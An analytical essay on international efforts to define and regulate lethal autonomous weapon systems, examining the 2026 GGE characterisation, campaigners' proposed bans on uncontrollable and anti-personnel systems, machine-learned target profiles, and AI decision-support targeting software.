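On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted, by consensus, a report that characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems. Paragraph 25 of the report describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its human operator, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

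This characterisation is based on what the machine does, unlike Article 36's rule, which is based on what people have not done. Because of this difference, participants argued for years over which verbs to use. Sari found that they had used "identify" in at least five senses, from detecting an object to classifying it as a lawful target. The Chair's November 2024 draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target. The Chair had removed "identify" by May 2025, considering it part of selecting, but the word was in the text again by December.

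The drafters included a clause under which a weapon can count as autonomous even if people have determined the set of potential targets or their characteristics. Without it, a government could argue that its officers had identified the targets by writing the target profile, so the weapon did not identify its own targets and was not autonomous. A second clause excludes a weapon when the people responsible for the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets.

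Delegates asked what a "specific group of targets" was. According to a United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, answered on the final day that it means a grouping the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the system picks. A weapon ordered to attack "any tank in this valley" therefore still falls within the characterisation, but one ordered to attack a column that scouts have just found does not.

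Here the governments' scope is narrower than Article 36's. If a commander sends heat-seeking munitions against that column, nobody evaluates the sensor data or decides which vehicle each munition will hit, so Article 36's scope would include the attack. The Geneva characterisation apparently would not, even if a bus full of refugees had joined the column since the scouts saw it. The two also differ on mines. Sari reports that the Group widely regards mines as outside its subject and adequately covered by the existing protocol, and adds that a mine merely reacts rather than choosing between targets.

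The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the words "capable of". In den Bosch recorded that a system's capability matters, not its main function or intended purpose. A drone that can hunt for tanks by itself has the relevant capability even when its operator picks the tank, yet the clause on specific targets seems to exclude it in that case. The sensible reading is that the drone belongs in the category because of its capability, and the clause exempts only the attack in which the operator picks the target. A treaty would need to spell this out, because duties on design and testing have to apply before anyone knows how an army will use the drone.

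According to EJIL: Talk!, Sari thinks "capable of" and "operating together" may also cover too much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the category to parts the weapon needed in order to work. A military weather station, for example, may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that "operating together" means much the same as the old wording. Sari doubts this because modern forces link many sensors, computers and weapons in networks. One sensor might find a target, another confirm it and a third guide the missile, and their roles might change an hour later.

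Sari argues that the new wording, read literally, could cover equipment simply because it might contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review that equipment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, as they would a weapon. This reading seems too broad, since paragraph 25 applies the capability test to the combination, and a weather station cannot attack anything on its own. Sari's point about changing networks is harder to answer, because a reviewer cannot test every combination a network might form, and the ones that matter may not exist until the battle begins. Article 36's rule has the same problem, because it also covers systems whose parts are spread across several machines.

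The last big change to the opening sentence added "loss of life"; the June 2026 version that Sari quotes did not mention death. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, addressed this in a separate clause, under which a weapon still qualified if it was used only to injure people or destroy objects. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft characterisation "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The Chair was still circulating suggestions for paragraph 25 on 31 August, the first day of the final session, according to UNODA's list of documents.

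If the new phrase meant that a weapon counts only when it kills someone, it would gut the characterisation, because nobody can know that in advance. In den Bosch's statement, in the United Nations transcript, rules this out. He recorded that "is capable of" also governs the manner of engagement, so it is enough that the system could kill. A Phalanx gun qualifies on this reading, although its usual targets are missiles, because it can also shoot down an aircraft with a crew. (Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets but does not select them, so its status may not be beyond dispute.)

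The Geneva wording would exclude weapons that cannot kill. Excluding a launcher that throws nets over small drones would matter little, but excluding a system that automatically stuns or injures people might leave a serious gap. The system's maker would insist that it was not lethal, and the dispute would depend on how often such devices kill. Article 36's rule avoids this problem because it covers any application of force. The Geneva wording is also provisional. Türkiye stressed on the final day that paragraph 25 is only descriptive and does not prejudge future understandings.

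### Software that recommends targets

Neither scope rule covers an AI decision-support system whose recommendations a person approves before each strike. An example is Israel's Habsora, described in news reports on the war in Gaza. According to Sari, it reportedly combines phone, image and location data to check, for instance, that a flagged phone is at a particular address, and then generates an alert. People then decide whether to attack. Because a person sets the time and place, the system does not meet Article 36's conditions, and the approval is a human intervention under the Geneva wording.

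Some participants nevertheless wanted the Group to address decision-support systems, arguing that its mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons, which is broader than the weapons themselves. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports this argument but notes that the Group's draft characterisation of these weapons would not extend to decision-support systems.

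The argument for including weapons that need an operator's approval to fire is that the operator can approve targets without judging them. Two drones might use the same recognition software. One fires when it finds a match, while the other displays the match and waits for its operator, who has two seconds and always presses "yes". People on the ground face almost the same danger from both, but only the first is an autonomous weapon. If the treaty covered only autonomous weapons, an army could exempt the first drone by adding an approval button.

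However, requiring a person to press the button at least identifies someone who could have refused and can be held responsible. Decision-support software also varies widely. Sari finds AI tools at every stage of military targeting, from sorting satellite images to ranking possible targets, although none automates the whole process. A weapons treaty that covered them all would regulate much of what happens in a military headquarters, and governments that already resist rules on weapons would be even less likely to accept it.

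It makes sense to keep such software out of the weapons treaty, but drafters still need to address the drone with the two-second button. A weapon is covered only if it meets all three of Article 36's conditions, one of which is that no person has evaluated the sensor data. The drone is not covered, because an operator who presses "yes" to a displayed match sets both the time and the place of the strike. Drafters could cover it by making the lack of a real evaluation enough by itself. Courts would then have to decide what counts as a real evaluation, which is hard to prove, though the time available and the information on the screen would be good evidence.

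Article 36 has chosen to propose separate rules instead. In Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. They want those rules to do four things:

- prevent AI-driven systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions
- recognise people's right to refuse the use of their personal data in these systems
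- require traceability
- make states disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results

They reject the argument that such software could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. They write that so far they have seen more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh harm that has already occurred. This is a fair objection to relying on promises, but it does not show that every use of the software increases harm. A tool that warned an officer that a proposed target was next to a school would be worth having, and the proposed halt would not affect such a tool unless it also recommended targets.

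The "primary basis" rule raises the same difficulty as "meaningful". An officer who approves a recommendation can nearly always point to other intelligence. The rule would work better if it required evidence that did not come from the software, and enough time to examine it. The right to refuse is even harder to apply in wartime, because a family under bombardment cannot ask the enemy's intelligence service to delete its phone records. It is more likely to work against companies, which Article 36 says should be required to protect people's data rights. Traceability is the most practical of the four, because software can log what it recommended, what data it used, and how long the officer took to approve the recommendation. Armies could keep those records from the public and still give them to investigators.

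## The ban on systems that cannot be meaningfully controlled

The proposed treaty covers both the Phalanx and the Harpy, but its drafters did not want to outlaw every weapon it covers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots limited its first ban to weapons that lack meaningful human control "by their nature", which it explained in its FAQ as referring to how they are designed rather than how they are used. The ban covers a weapon that even a careful crew could not control. If a careful crew could control it but a careless one might not, the weapon stays lawful and the crew has to meet the positive obligations.

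No crew, however well trained, could control a munition that hunts for vehicles until its fuel runs out and has no timer, boundary or means of recall. If the manufacturer added a timer and a boundary, the design might be acceptable, and the fault would lie with any officer who set the timer to three days over a city.

The ban also covers development and production, so a government could not build an uncontrollable weapon even if it promised never to switch it on.

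Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) compares this ban with the Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws anti-personnel mines that their victims set off but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Both kinds may contain the same explosive, but they differ in how they are triggered, which an inspector can check.

The same drone can attack with or without an operator choosing the target, depending on its software, which is harder to inspect than hardware. Article 36 (2024) concluded that rules should focus on how people understand and control the process that leads to a strike, not on physical objects. This approach works well for duties on use but less well for a ban on what a weapon is "by nature", because an army could change that overnight by installing new software.

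### Target profiles that change after activation

In November 2019, Article 36 named two features that might make a weapon too complex to control. The easier one to recognise is a target profile that changes after activation without a commander's approval.

Suppose a munition is searching for tanks, and the enemy starts hiding them under tarpaulins. The munition's software detects this and adds tarpaulin-covered shapes to its target profile. The commander who launched it judged the risk to civilians using the old profile, but the munition will now attack a farmer's covered lorry. Article 36 objected in its paper on target profiles that the commander's legal judgement no longer matches how the weapon operates.

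Weapons reviews might not catch the problem. A defence ministry could argue that its reviewers had approved the munition's ability to learn, so the weapon had not changed when it learned something. Article 36 thought this argument would badly undermine the purpose of reviews, and it is right, because reviewers can assess little about a weapon if they do not know what it will attack.

The group did not object to changes between uses if someone had approved the new profile and the commander understood it. Its position on changes during use softened slightly. In August 2019 it suggested a ban on any profile that "can change" in operation, but the November version makes an exception for changes that a human commander approves. The exception is practical because headquarters might need to send a munition the signature of a new enemy radar, but it creates a loophole if the commander only has to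 tap a screen to approve a change.

Calibration is a borderline case. An infrared sensor may raise its threshold as the sun warms the road, so that the munition still targets objects ten degrees hotter than their surroundings. The kind of object it attacks stays the same. The Campaign wrote of "critical system parameters" that change without human authorisation, and a treaty that defined "critical" could exclude such routine adjustments from the ban.

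Several governments shared the worry behind this ban. *'Autonomous' weapons* (Minor, 2020) reviewed 30 commentaries and working papers that states had submitted to the CCW that year. Switzerland was concerned about systems that might "evolve", and Sweden about systems that set their own goals. Germany wanted the talks to focus on advanced systems, and its foreign minister had already called for a ban on them. A ban on self-changing profiles could therefore appeal to governments that disagree about the treaty's wider scope.

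### Target profiles learned from data

Article 36's other example is a target profile built by machine learning, where commanders do not know which characteristics will trigger an attack. Banning such profiles could affect many more weapons, because neural networks are now the standard way to recognise objects in images.

To build such a profile, developers train a network on thousands of labelled pictures of tanks and other objects, adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. In use, the weapon's camera supplies an image, the network scores it, and the weapon fires if the score passes a threshold. The target profile consists of every image that would pass. Nobody can write it down, whereas an anti-vehicle mine's profile might be "heavier than 150 kilograms".

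Article 36 feared that commanders would not be able to foresee false positives, or matches with things they did not intend to attack. A system trained to recognize tanks, for example, might match objects that look nothing like a tank to a person, because its network had learned to respond to a texture or pattern of shadow that happened to be common in its training pictures.

The group asks governments separately about users who know the intended target but not the physical characteristics that trigger an attack, and about users who do not know what else the weapon might attack. A commander could know from trials that the weapon ignores buses but sometimes mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, without knowing which characteristics trigger an attack.

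Conversely, people can know exactly what triggers a weapon without realising who could trigger it, as happened with a common anti-vehicle mine. The mine takes 150 kilograms of force to set off, and Article 36 cites research from Loughborough University which found that a skipping child can exert more than that.

Civilians are in greater danger when a commander doesn't know what else might match a weapon's target profile than when the commander doesn't know the exact sensor values behind an attack. Article 36 accepted that a commander need not know those values, provided that testers have identified what triggers the weapon and told the commander. On that view, an army could use a neural network if it had tested the network well enough.

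Poor testing can make a simpler weapon just as hard to predict. The SMArt 155 and BONUS artillery munitions identify targets by heat and shape patterns associated with military vehicles. A 2010 legal commentary quoted by Article 36 found that it was "not known what analysis has been done" of how such profiles compare with those of civilian objects. More tests could fill that gap, and a ban on weapons that are uncontrollable by nature should apply only where testing cannot resolve such uncertainty.

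### A neural network that recognises armoured vehicles

Suppose an army wants a munition that uses a neural network to find armoured vehicles. The network stays fixed during flight, so its target profile does too. Testers try it on 3,000 civilian vehicles, and it matches none of them to that profile.

After this result, the testers can be fairly confident that the network wrongly matches fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, but they cannot conclude that it never makes mistakes. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of a clean test would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

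At that rate, a munition that scanned 50 civilian vehicles near the front would have about a 5% chance of wrongly matching at least one. If it scanned 2,000 in a city, the chance would be about 86%, assuming the errors are independent. The munition uses the same network in both places, but a commander might reasonably launch it near the front and not in the city. This supports limits on use rather than a ban.

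However, the calculation holds only if the test vehicles resemble those in the battle. A trial with clean lorries in summer may be a poor guide to burnt-out cars in snow, or to a tractor loaded with a family's furniture. Testers cannot be sure which of these differences matter unless they know which features the network relies on. The best reason to care about those features is that knowing them helps testers judge how far their results apply elsewhere.

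The drafters' various wordings give different answers for this munition:

| Wording | Would the treaty ban the munition? |
|---|---|
| Article 36, November 2019: commanders do not know the characteristics that trigger an attack | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Campaign, November 2019: too complex to understand, with "unpredictable and inexplicable effects" | Probably not, if trials make its effects predictable |
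| Campaign, February 2020: too complex to understand, with "unpredictable or inexplicable effects" | Probably, because nobody can fully explain its matches |
| Minor, October 2020: operators cannot sufficiently predict or understand its effects | Depends on the trials |
| Article 36, May 2024: users cannot meet the positive obligations | Depends on the trials and the intended use |

The Campaign may well have changed "and" to "or" by accident, but the change reverses the likely result. A network can be predictable, in that it rarely makes mistakes, and still be inexplicable, in that nobody can say why it made a particular mistake.

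### Explaining a network and limiting its errors

Engineers have tools that show which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested one in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, so that it learned to detect snow. Ten of their 27 subjects trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing the explanations. A weapons tester might use a similar tool to discover that a network was responding to muddy tracks instead of tanks.

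Such tools can also give false reassurance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the internal numbers of trained networks and found that some popular methods still produced almost the same explanations, so those explanations could not have revealed much about what the networks had learned. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that none of the newer networks they tested was easier for people to understand than one from almost a decade earlier.

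Another approach is to prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not alter the network's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter did this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) for a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of the test images, provided the change stayed below a certain small size. But the guarantee covers only slight changes to pixels, and improvised armour changes a lorry's appearance much more than that.

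These methods may have improved since, and they can already help testers find mistakes. None of these studies shows how to turn a network into a rule that a commander could read. A treaty that required such a rule would ban most weapons that recognise targets with neural networks.

### A strict ban or a loose one

A strict ban could perversely outlaw a neural network that avoids hitting most buses but allow an infrared munition that hits the first warm engine it detects. The munition would be allowed because the commander understands how it chooses its targets.

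A supporter of the strict ban could reply that the commander at least knows to keep the infrared munition away from buses, but has no similar guidance for avoiding the network's stranger mistakes. This argument is reasonable against poorly tested networks, but much weaker when the army has good evidence of how often the network makes mistakes in similar conditions. A loose ban would prohibit too little, because almost any manufacturer could produce some test results and declare the weapon predictable.

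Campaigners have moved away from naming a specific technology. In October 2020, Human Rights Watch gave complex systems with machine-learning algorithms as its example of systems that cannot be meaningfully controlled. Minor, writing for Article 36 that month, focused instead on whether operators could foresee a system's effects. By 2024, Article 36 preferred to judge machine learning case by case.

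The ICRC had gone further in one respect in 2021, when it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used" in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The words "or used" make the ban depend on how a weapon is used as well as on its nature, so the munition in the example could be lawful in a desert and prohibited in a city.

Judging weapons by their effects is more sensible than banning machine learning outright, but it makes the rule somewhat less clear. It also weakens the stigma the Campaign wanted a ban to create, because a munition's legality would depend on a confidential test report. States could restore some clarity by banning self-changing profiles and requiring armies to show they had tested learned profiles in conditions like those on the intended battlefield.

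Treaty negotiators would need to decide what a ban on development means for neural networks. Engineers cannot know whether a network will be predictable until they have developed and tested it. The Campaign's FAQ would ban research only if the technology had no other use or the researchers explicitly intended it for fully autonomous weapons. This protects civilian research, but it does not help a military laboratory that intends to build a controllable weapon and does not yet know whether it can. The ban would work better if it allowed testing but prohibited production of any system that failed.

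### Overlap with the ban on indiscriminate weapons

Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons that people cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Using a weapon that nobody could control would presumably violate this rule, so a government might question the need for another ban.

The Campaign answers that the treaty would also cover development, production and policing. The point about development is only partly convincing, because states that have joined the Protocol must already review new weapons during development. But as the group Article 36 noted, reviewers apply existing rules, and no existing rule explicitly addresses a weapon that develops its own target profile.

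A weapon is not indiscriminate just because its makers cannot explain its rare mistakes. Lawyers usually ask whether an army could direct the weapon at a lawful target in normal or expected use. The armoured-vehicle network could pass that test in a desert full of tanks, even if using it in a town would be reckless.

The objection is therefore strong against a loose ban, because a treaty that prohibited only weapons nobody could ever use lawfully would add little to the existing rules for armed conflict. A stricter ban would add more, since it could outlaw a weapon that was usually accurate but made mistakes nobody could foresee. Governments that rely on neural networks would have more reason to resist a stricter ban.

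### The charge of circularity

The Campaign's version of the ban is circular, like its early definition of a fully autonomous weapon. It outlaws weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, but the components meant to explain control are all optional. States that signed would therefore decide only afterward which weapons were uncontrollable and so banned.

The Campaign's comparison with command responsibility does not fully resolve this, because courts have already defined "effective control" as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, while "meaningful human control" has no settled definition.

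The Mine Ban Treaty provides a better answer. As the Campaign acknowledged, the treaty does not use the word "control", although it prohibits mines that people cannot control once they have laid them. Its negotiators instead defined the banned mines by their design, as those "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A ban on profiles that change without approval would work similarly, because an investigator could apply it without first deciding what meaningful control is.

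Article 36's 2024 proposal avoids circularity differently, by tying the ban to positive obligations that it describes separately. States would still have to argue about how much understanding is sufficient, but they would be arguing about evidence such as trial results and training records.

This solution makes the ban depend heavily on the duties and could make the ban redundant. If users may not activate a weapon they do not sufficiently understand, they already may not activate one that nobody can understand. The ban adds something only if it also stops governments from producing such weapons. The Campaign's 2019 text explicitly prohibited production, but Article 36's 2024 example of a possible rule prohibits only use, which would still allow governments to stockpile the weapons.

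## The ban on systems that target people

A weapon could meet every requirement that Stop Killer Robots has set for human control and still violate the second ban in its proposed treaty. One example would be a sentry gun that guards 200 metres of fence for one night and fires at anything with the heat shape of a person. Its crew have trained on it for months, so they understand it and can predict what it will do. They have limited it in time and space, and a supervisor watches a screen with a stop button at hand. The ban on uncontrollable systems would not cover this gun, but the ban on systems that target people would, because the gun fires when it detects a human shape.

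The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) applies this ban to weapons whose target profiles are "intended to represent people". A profile might rely on weight, heat, movement or biometrics such as a face, and it might match everyone, certain groups or one individual. The Campaign wanted these weapons banned "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". The ban would not affect piloted drones, because it covers only weapons that find their own victims.

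The rule does not depend on control, so nobody has to settle what "meaningful" means before applying it. Moyes emphasized this in *Machines not targeting people*, a podcast for Article 36 (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021). He expected many rules on autonomous weapons to be open-ended, leaving states to work out their meaning together over time. But he thought a ban on using sensors to target people would be clear enough to put pressure even on states that never joined the treaty.

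The ban still needs careful drafting, because an army could claim that its munition targets rifles or helmets, not people. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording that would close this gap by covering any profile that "otherwise represents" a person. The ban also has to apply to what triggers an attack rather than to all recognition of people, because a weapon may need to recognise people to hold its fire when someone walks into view.

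### How the ban became a firm demand

Article 36 (2019) supported this ban from the start, whereas the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at first treated it as optional. The Campaign's advisory note of July 2021 made a full case for it. The ban is a separate item in a list of the Campaign's demands in *CCW Report Vol. 9 No. 2*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a feminist disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks. In December, Human Rights Watch (2021) urged governments to back a treaty that "bans autonomous weapons systems that target people".

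The ICRC had recommended a similar ban in May 2021, which probably made it easier for the Campaign to commit to one. Governments were harder to persuade. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) listed the weak treatment of anti-personnel systems as one of two main gaps in the states' draft, and the ban was still missing from the draft in August 2026. On 3 December 2026 the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "the urgent need to revisit" a specific prohibition.

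### Dignity and "digital dehumanisation"

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), produced with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, contains the campaigners' most detailed argument from dignity. It argues that because every person has inherent worth, anyone who kills without considering that worth violates the victim's dignity, even if the killing is otherwise lawful. On this view, how the killer reaches the decision matters as well as who dies.

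Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon could not meet this standard because it cannot understand the value of a life, has no compassion to hold it back, and treats people as data, which campaigners call "digital dehumanisation". A developer describes a human being as a set of sensor readings months or years before any attack, when nobody in particular is in danger. When the weapon later strikes, no person considers the individual it is about to kill. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) likewise objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

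Maya Brehm made a related argument in *Targeting people*, a November 2019 policy note for Article 36. The law permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier asleep may decide to leave him alone. An army that programs the decision in advance gives up that discretion. Brehm also thought that the people responsible for killing someone should be able to explain why they killed that person, which they may be unable to do if an opaque algorithm chose the target.

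Compassion is the weakest of Human Rights Watch's three reasons, because it depends on how soldiers behave. The report quotes a retired US Army Ranger who found an "intense resistance" to killing in most men. Historians dispute some of the wartime interviews behind that idea, and many soldiers have killed prisoners and civilians.

The dignity argument is also in tension with a ban that applies whether or not a human is in control. In 2019 the Campaign blamed the loss of dignity largely on the absence of meaningful human control. But if a commander studies a small area, decides that the people in it should be attacked, and launches a weapon that operates for ten minutes, a human has deliberated about their deaths, though not about each one. The remaining objection is that a sensor reading stands in for a person. This is less persuasive on its own, since a pilot with a thermal camera also sees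 a patch of heat. The important difference is that the pilot may notice if the person raises their hands to surrender.

### Surrender, wounds and civilian status

An army could program a weapon to attack only certain people in an area, or everyone in it. The Campaign's advisory note objects to both.

A weapon that attacks only certain people has to tell them apart from the rest, and the legal categories do not correspond to anything a sensor can measure. Brehm pointed out that detecting a firearm, even together with the holder's clothing, gestures, height and location, would not show that the person was a lawful target. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect livestock, and a surrendering soldier may still have one on his back. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2023), argues that recognising surrender from body language takes cultural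 understanding, which biometric markers would not provide.

Brehm's main evidence came from "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who showed patterns of behaviour associated with terrorism but whose identities the attackers did not know. Although people took part in every decision to strike, critics objected that the patterns did not match the legal definition of a target and that the evidence for a match was often thin. Taking people out of the decision would not fix either problem.

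If the weapon attacks everyone in an area, the commander has to be sure that everyone there will remain a lawful target until it stops. Unlike a tank, a soldier may be unconscious an hour after launch and no longer a lawful target. The ICRC considers it "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile the use of autonomous weapons against people with the rule of distinction, because people in war can move and behave in endless ways.

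"Impossible" may prove too strong. Software that recognises raised hands or a body lying still is not hard to imagine, and a commander could restrict a weapon to a place and time where few people's status is likely to change. But recognising surrender would not be enough. If a drone reliably spared anyone with raised hands, soldiers could raise theirs until it flew away and then go back to fighting. Infantry can deal with this by taking prisoners, which a drone cannot do on its own. An army whose enemies kept exploiting the feature would be tempted to switch it off.

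The case for a ban is stronger in policing, where officers may kill only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch notes that a frightened person may behave differently in front of a machine than in front of an officer, and that the machine might classify this fear as a threat. Police also learn to talk people down, and a weapon that could do so is unlikely to be developed. There is little need for a police robot that selects whom to shoot without human control, so a ban would have few drawbacks in policing.

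### Bias by sex, race, age and disability

Errors would affect some groups more than others. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. The error rate for light-skinned men was at most 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, it was more than 20% in one system and more than 34% in the other two. These figures show that a system can be very accurate for one group and very unreliable for another, and that a single average would hide the difference. They do not predict how often a weapon would attack the wrong person, because a weapon would be performing a different task.

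Young men face a different danger because most combatants in military records are men, so a network trained on those records may learn to treat being male as a sign of being a combatant. The correlation is real and would improve the network's score in testing, so a developer could not dismiss it as a random fault. The law still forbids attacking a man on the grounds that people like him are often soldiers. Moyes said in the podcast that some militaries already treat men of a certain age as combatants, and he expected autonomous weapons to entrench the practice.

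People with disabilities may look or move in ways that developers did not anticipate. Human Rights Watch suggests that a weapon might mistake a shiny metal cane for a gun, or challenge a person who cannot hear or speak and classify their silence as defiance. According to the report, one scholar tested a model that would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. With additional data, the model made the same error with greater confidence.

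More representative data would often help. Human Rights Watch accepts that it might reduce errors, but objects that collecting it could mean more surveillance of the groups in question. Soldiers are biased too. Human Rights Watch replies that people can learn to check their prejudices and can be held to account, which is true but does not show that they do better on average than autonomous weapons. A fair comparison would need error rates for soldiers in similar situations, which are very hard to obtain.

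Bias is a good reason to ban weapons that sort people into groups. It is a weaker reason to ban a weapon that fires at any human shape, because such a weapon does not sort people, although it could still fail to recognise a wheelchair user as someone who should be spared. The Campaign needs the argument about indiscriminate attacks to support a ban on weapons that fire at any human shape.

### How protective norms could weaken

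Brehm also worried about what armies would do to make these weapons seem acceptable. One method, which she called a "work-around", is to change the surroundings to suit the weapon. If a gun cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, an army can order civilians out and treat anyone who remains as an enemy. People in such an exclusion zone may in practice have to prove that they are not targets, which reverses the law's presumption that they are civilians. People too old, ill or poor to leave would be in the most danger.

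Armies already fence minefields and warn civilians before attacks, so exclusion zones are not new, and they can save lives. Brehm answered that fencing limits the damage from existing weapons, whereas people should expect a new weapon to make lawful conduct easier. This seems a reasonable standard for adopting a weapon, though it would also rule out many ordinary weapons if states applied it consistently.

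The other method is to promise that future technology will solve the problem. Brehm's example was the "ethical governor", software proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin to block a robot from firing unlawfully. She objected that such proposals treat legal judgement as a calculation. Moyes added that the law depends on people judging each uncertain case afresh. A machine's categories have to be fixed in advance, and the more armies rely on them, the more they could replace the legal ones.

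This is the campaigners' most speculative argument, because it predicts how institutions would change over decades and the weapons are still rare. But the history of signature strikes suggests the concern is realistic, because targeting people by a rough category can become routine even while humans remain in charge.

### A crewed tank

The ban would not apply to a munition that recognises a tank by its heat and shape, even though the strike may kill three or four people, because the target profile represents a vehicle. The Campaign's advisory note leaves such weapons to the treaty's other rules, including the ban on uncontrollable systems.

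The distinction has a sound legal basis. The ICRC counts tanks, missiles, radars and warships as military objectives by nature, so their status is unlikely to change between launch and impact. The distinction is also practical, because a ban that protected everyone inside a military vehicle would outlaw most autonomous weapons that attack tanks, ships or aircraft, and the states that own those weapons would stay out of the treaty.

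The distinction is much harder to defend on grounds of dignity. The tank's crew are killed without anyone considering them as individuals, just as soldiers on foot would be. Minor and colleagues respond that the ban is meant to draw a moral line against machines that sense people and treat them as objects. That explains where the line is, but it doesn't address the crew's dignity. Brehm was more candid, acknowledging that many of her objections apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, though she thought the use of those weapons might be justifiable in limited circumstances.

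Targeting a vehicle can be almost the same as targeting a person. A motorcycle's rider is completely exposed, so a profile of a moving motorcycle is in effect a profile of a person sitting on one. An army could use it to hunt individual soldiers without formally targeting people. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would prevent this, since an ordinary motorcycle is not military by nature. The ban therefore works much better alongside a limit on types of target.

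Some governments might prefer this ban alone. Brehm described a German army paper of October 2019 whose definition of the problem excluded weapons intended mainly for use against tanks, ships, aircraft or projectiles, weapons with several purposes, and weapons that use "less-lethal" force. The paper suggested that banning lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. Under that approach, no new rule would apply to a munition that attacked buses by mistake or a robot that fired rubber bullets at a crowd.

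### A perimeter gun

Sentry guns that can target people already exist. The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DoDAAM, is technically able to fire at a person without human intervention. Sohrabi recalled in the podcast that, according to a DoDAAM engineer, the company added a step requiring human input because customers feared the gun might make a mistake and asked for the change.

Minor argued that even an area with no civilians may contain wounded soldiers, whom the gun must not attack. Her point applies even if, as a supporter of the fully automatic mode could argue, the gun stays in one place behind a fence, where no civilian has any reason to be. A border fence is also one of the likelier places for an unarmed person to appear, perhaps a refugee or a deserter trying to surrender. Minor also objected to "kill boxes", areas from which an army tells civilians to stay away,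 for much the same reason that Brehm objected to work-arounds.

Minor saw the customers' caution as a sign of an emerging norm, but they may simply not have trusted the gun, in which case their caution could disappear as the software improves. Their choice does show that the ban would impose little burden here. The army can connect a fixed gun to its operators by cable, so an enemy cannot cut the link by jamming radio, and a guard needs only a few seconds to look at a screen. The gun would remain lawful as long as a person decided on each target, although a guard who approved every alert without looking would defeat the purpose of the ban.

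### Soldiers in a trench

The ban is hardest to defend on an active front line. In one hypothetical case, ten soldiers are holding a trench far from any civilians, and three of them are too badly wounded to fight. Jamming has cut the radio links to the attackers' piloted drones. The attacking officer could shell the trench, which might kill all ten, or launch drones that recognise human shapes, with software that identifies two of the wounded men and spares them. The drones would attack the seven soldiers who can still fight and the third wounded man, whom the law protects, while the shells would endanger all three wounded men. The proposed treaty would allow the shelling and forbid the drones.

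The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. It points to the wounded, people trying to surrender, and the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that sent enough drones to attack every human shape in a trench until none moved would come very close to denying quarter.

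The drones and the shells also differ legally. An artillery crew directs its fire at a position, but on the ICRC's reading, each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a person is a separate attack, so a drone strike on a wounded man makes him the object of an attack. A defender of the drones could answer that Additional Protocol I protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should in the circumstances recognise, as *hors de combat*, and that the officer could not see into the trench. Lawyers would then have to decide whether an officer may rely on ignorance that results from the choice of weapon.

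The comparison with shelling also depends on the officer having no other option. Armies already control some drones through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, and a pilot using one could see all three wounded men. However, cables limit a drone's range, and each drone still needs a pilot. An army short of pilots would give up a real advantage by accepting the ban, and in some cases its soldiers, and perhaps a few of the enemy's wounded, would be harmed as a result.

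### The case against the ban

The trench illustrates a broader objection: the law does not require anyone to reflect on the worth of each combatant before killing them. It generally allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants who are sleeping, eating or retreating, though lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who could easily capture a combatant must do so. A missile launched from a hundred kilometres away kills people whom nobody has seen, and this respects their dignity no more than killing them with a drone does. If dignity requires individual consideration, armies have been violating it since they first used artillery, which the campaigners do not propose to ban.

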